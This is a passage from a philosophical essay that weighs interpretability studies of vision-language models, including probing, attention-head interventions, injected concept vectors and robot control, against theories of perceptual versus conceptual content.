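| Parts with the same use | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Same art style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

In most tasks the model did about the same with a blank image as with the real one. It also tended to choose the same letters in both conditions, so its answers partly reflect the language model's biases. Similar readings of the language model's own layers generally still worked, so the visual information had not been lost before reaching them. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only a little. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned one component at a time, with the same number of adjustable weights, most tasks improved most when they tuned the language model.

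Shahgir and colleagues proposed an explanation in terms of names. They gave models two images containing four shapes each and asked which shape in the second matched a marked shape in the first. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 54.1% of the familiar shapes when answering immediately and 97.3% when it could reason in words first. For squiggles, the figures were 29.0% and 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But comparing the model's internal activations for the shapes gave the right answer for 74.2% of the squiggles.

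They then taught the model to give individual squiggles arbitrary names, using tasks that did not involve comparing images. Its accuracy at matching squiggles rose to 86.0% with names of ordinary objects, 70.2% with names of people and 62.8% with random strings of characters. The model now relied on the names in its written reasoning, for example choosing shape D because both it and the marked shape were a "brick".

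This is what the state view predicts, but only if a new label counts as a concept. On that reading, the model's visual state registers a shape for which the model has no concept, and the model can judge that two shapes match only after it acquires one. A label lets the model recognise the shape again, but nobody tested whether the model could use the label in a wide range of other thoughts.

The state view faces a more serious difficulty. When Shahgir and colleagues trained the model directly on matching squiggles, without names, it got 98.7% of new squiggles right, and up to 99.4% of small mazes, which it had never seen in training. So it doesn't need names for the task. A conceptualist like McDowell could say that the training gave it a demonstrative concept, "that shape", which it can use while both images are in its input. A defender of the state view would then have to show that the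 untrained model's visual state did not already involve the same concept.

Zhang doubts that names explain the failure. Shahgir and colleagues compared activations at locations they had marked, whereas the model has to find those locations itself. Each target was also an exact copy of the original shape, so such a comparison succeeds nearly every time at the encoder's output simply because the pixels match.

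Zhang therefore put a probe at the position from which the model answers. For squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right answer 41% of the time, and the probe identified it 64% of the time. After correction for the model's preference for certain letters, the probe's accuracy was higher than the model's by 21.3 percentage points on squiggles and 19.0 on nameable shapes. The task was easier with nameable shapes, but the gap was only slightly smaller.

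The model also did not rely on the information that the probe had found. Removing that information, or making it up to four times stronger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The information therefore does not meet Harding's condition of use, so it was not a representation that the model was failing to report.

The model had a different problem with photographs of different objects of the same type. The image positions contained information about which parts correspond, but the model compared them only weakly, and the result never reached the position from which it answers. Zhang then retrained only the parts of a few attention heads that determine which positions they attend to, about 0.02% of the model's weights, and accuracy rose by 25 to 28 points.

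That result also weakens an argument for the content view, which is that the language model cannot use the encoder's detail because the detail has a kind of content that thought cannot take over. If that were the reason, it would be surprising that redirecting a few heads helps so much. A defender can still say that the heads convert one kind of content into another, but the argument then depends on that claim about conversion, and the model's original failure to use the detail does not support it.

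### When a picture contradicts stored knowledge

Researchers can set up a disagreement between seeing and believing, like the one in the Müller-Lyer illusion, by showing a model a picture that contradicts common sense. Ortu and colleagues paired pictures, such as one of a wolf howling at the sun, with unfinished sentences, such as "The wolf is howling at the". The model LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" became the most likely word at 26%. Across 436 such cases, the model gave the commonsense word the higher probability only 27% of the time when shown the picture.

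To find the components that determine which answer the model gives, they then picked the 20 attention heads that most strongly promoted the commonsense word and the 20 that most strongly promoted the word that matched the picture. At the last position, the picture heads directed 61% of their attention to the image, and the commonsense heads 29%. Weakening the picture heads' attention to the image while strengthening the commonsense heads' attention to the text raised the share of commonsense answers from 27% to 74%. The opposite change lowered it to 16%.

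Ortu and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the picture heads to perceive images at all. Suppressing these heads' attention to the image did not affect how the model answered ordinary questions about what a picture contains, so they seem to matter mainly when the picture conflicts with stored knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found that disabling certain heads reversed 68–96% of the answers that followed stored knowledge but only 0.8–7.5% of those that followed the image. In a further analysis, it reversed up to 40.6% of the answers that followed the image. The image seems to determine the answer unless something in the model overrides it with stored knowledge.

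*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examined cases in which a model answers from stored knowledge instead of the image, such as calling a blue banana yellow. The model's hidden state encoded "blue" almost as strongly as when it answered correctly. In one model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, the encoding was somewhat stronger in the failures. In this respect, stored knowledge affects the model's visual state less than it affects human colour vision, in which a grey banana looks yellowish. But encoding strength is a crude measure that might miss a small shift in the represented hue.

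The picture and the stored knowledge can conflict even if they have different kinds of content, because a conflict requires only that they cannot both be correct. For example, a map can show a bridge where, according to a sentence, there is none, and Heck takes maps and sentences to have different kinds of content. The conflict would therefore support the state view only if contents had to be of the same kind to exclude each other, and defenders of the content view have no reason to accept that assumption.

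These cases may not involve a contradiction. The model has learned that bananas are generally yellow and that wolves are said to howl at the moon, and a picture of one blue banana is consistent with that. The picture and the learned information make different next words more likely, and the model may produce "moon" only by association, as it produces "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". By the standards for belief described earlier, researchers would need to show that the model relies on the same stored information across other tasks before calling this a conflict between perception and belief.

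In a cleaner experiment, researchers would first tell the model that the banana in the next picture is yellow, check that it draws conclusions from this, and then show it a picture of a blue banana. The perception-like and belief-like states would then be about the same banana. If the early visual state still encoded blue while the model kept reasoning as if the banana were yellow, the parallel with the Müller-Lyer illusion would be much closer.

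### An injected thought and a written sentence

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) compares a written sentence with something the experimenter puts directly into a model's activations.

Lindsey obtained a vector for a concept such as *bread* with the same kind of "Tell me about" prompt that Gurnee and colleagues used. Lindsey then gave the model an unrelated sentence and added the vector to its activations at the positions of that sentence. Lindsey asked the model which word it was thinking about in one version of the test, and asked it to repeat the sentence in the other.

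Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. For the first question, another model judged which of ten words the answer was closest to, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, the model had to reproduce the sentence exactly. All the Claude models in the study scored well above chance on answering both questions correctly for the same pair, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

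The model therefore keeps the text it reads separate from content injected over the same words. It uses the text when asked to copy and the injected content when asked about its thoughts. This difference in role resembles the difference between perceiving and thinking.

The experiment does not yet show one content in two roles, because the vector represents bread and the sentence is about something else. To test for a shared content, the sentence would have to mention bread in some trials, and the model would have to say whether the word was on the page, in its thoughts or both. A vector recorded at the word "bread" itself would also suit this test better. Lindsey took the vector from a point where the model was about to talk about bread, so it may be closer to an intention to speak than to the result of reading the word.

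Two of Lindsey's other observations come closer to showing the same content in two roles. In the first, the experimenter set the model's reply to a sentence to the single word "bread", then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the *bread* vector while the model was reading the sentence, it more often answered that it had meant to say the word. Injecting a different word's vector, or injecting *bread* after the reply, did not have this effect. So the same vector can serve as a thought to report or as a record of what the model intended.

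The second is an incidental finding. When Lindsey injected the vector for *dust* too strongly, the model wrote that there was "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if dust were part of its input, instead of reporting a thought about dust. Simply making the vector stronger would then have changed its role from that of a thought to that of a perception. This would support the state view only on the assumption that the vector keeps its content at a strength that also makes the model incoherent, and a single remark by a model in that condition is weak evidence.

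The main result has more ordinary explanations. Lindsey does not find it surprising, since earlier research had shown that middle and late layers hold representations more abstract than the words a model reads. Different attention heads could pick up the word forms or the abstract representation, depending on the question. The result also seems to depend on details of the prompt, since leaving out the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models perform much worse.

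Another experiment asked the model directly whether it detected an injected thought. Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, though the production models almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this experiment with large open-source models. Their models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify the concept. If Claude detects injections the same way, we can learn little about content from its detections. Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues found this ability in open models only after they had been trained as assistants. What counts as a "thought" for these models may therefore depend partly on how they learned to talk about themselves.

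None of these weaker readings removes the difference between copying and reporting. A defender of the content view could argue that the states have different contents, because copying a sentence requires the exact words while naming a thought requires only the concept. That seems right, but to establish a difference in *kind*, she must also claim that the model represents the identity of a word without concepts. This is less plausible for words than for shades of red, because words come from a fixed vocabulary and the model can combine them freely and talk about them.

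### Models that learn to act

The models discussed so far receive pictures and produce words or other pictures. Vision-language-action models also control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Developers train such models on images, language, and records of a robot's movements and the positions of its parts.

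Coelho Mollo and Millière think that an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and training or evolution selected it because carrying this information helped the system succeed. On this account, giving a model a camera isn't enough to make it represent the world, because a model that receives pixels might represent only patterns of pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot does not by itself change what the language model's states are about. Training that couples perception to action does make a difference, since some of the model's visual states may then persist because they help the robot act successfully.

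Such a history would make it clear when a visual state is wrong. If the state's function is to guide a gripper to a cup, and the cup is ten centimetres to the left of where the state directs the gripper, the state misrepresents where the cup is. This is less clear for a model that learns only by copying recorded movements, because training then selects whatever helps the model reproduce the recordings. Reaching the cup matters in training only because the people who made the recordings usually reached it.

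Robots also make one version of the content view easier to apply. Peacocke's scenarios need a body at their centre, which a model processing a still image lacks. A robot has a gripper and a camera, and it faces a particular direction. If someone turns it slightly to the left, the state that guides its reach has to change, while a belief-like state that the cup is on the table can stay the same.

A defender of the state view can answer that beliefs may also be centred on the believer, as when someone believes that the cup is in front of her. If the robot's visual state represents where the cup is relative to the gripper, a belief might have the same content. The content view holds only if the robot's beliefs are never centred in this way, or if a scenario contains something that no centred proposition can capture.

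Researchers could test the first of these assumptions by altering the state that guides the reach so that it represents the cup as further away, and then asking the robot whether it could pick up the cup without moving its base. If its answer and its reach changed together, both would depend on the cup's distance from its body. On a consumer-based theory, that would be good evidence that a visual state and a judgement can share a body-centred content. If only the reach changed, the judgement might rest on separate information about the same distance, and the researchers would have to find the state behind the answer before comparing the two contents.
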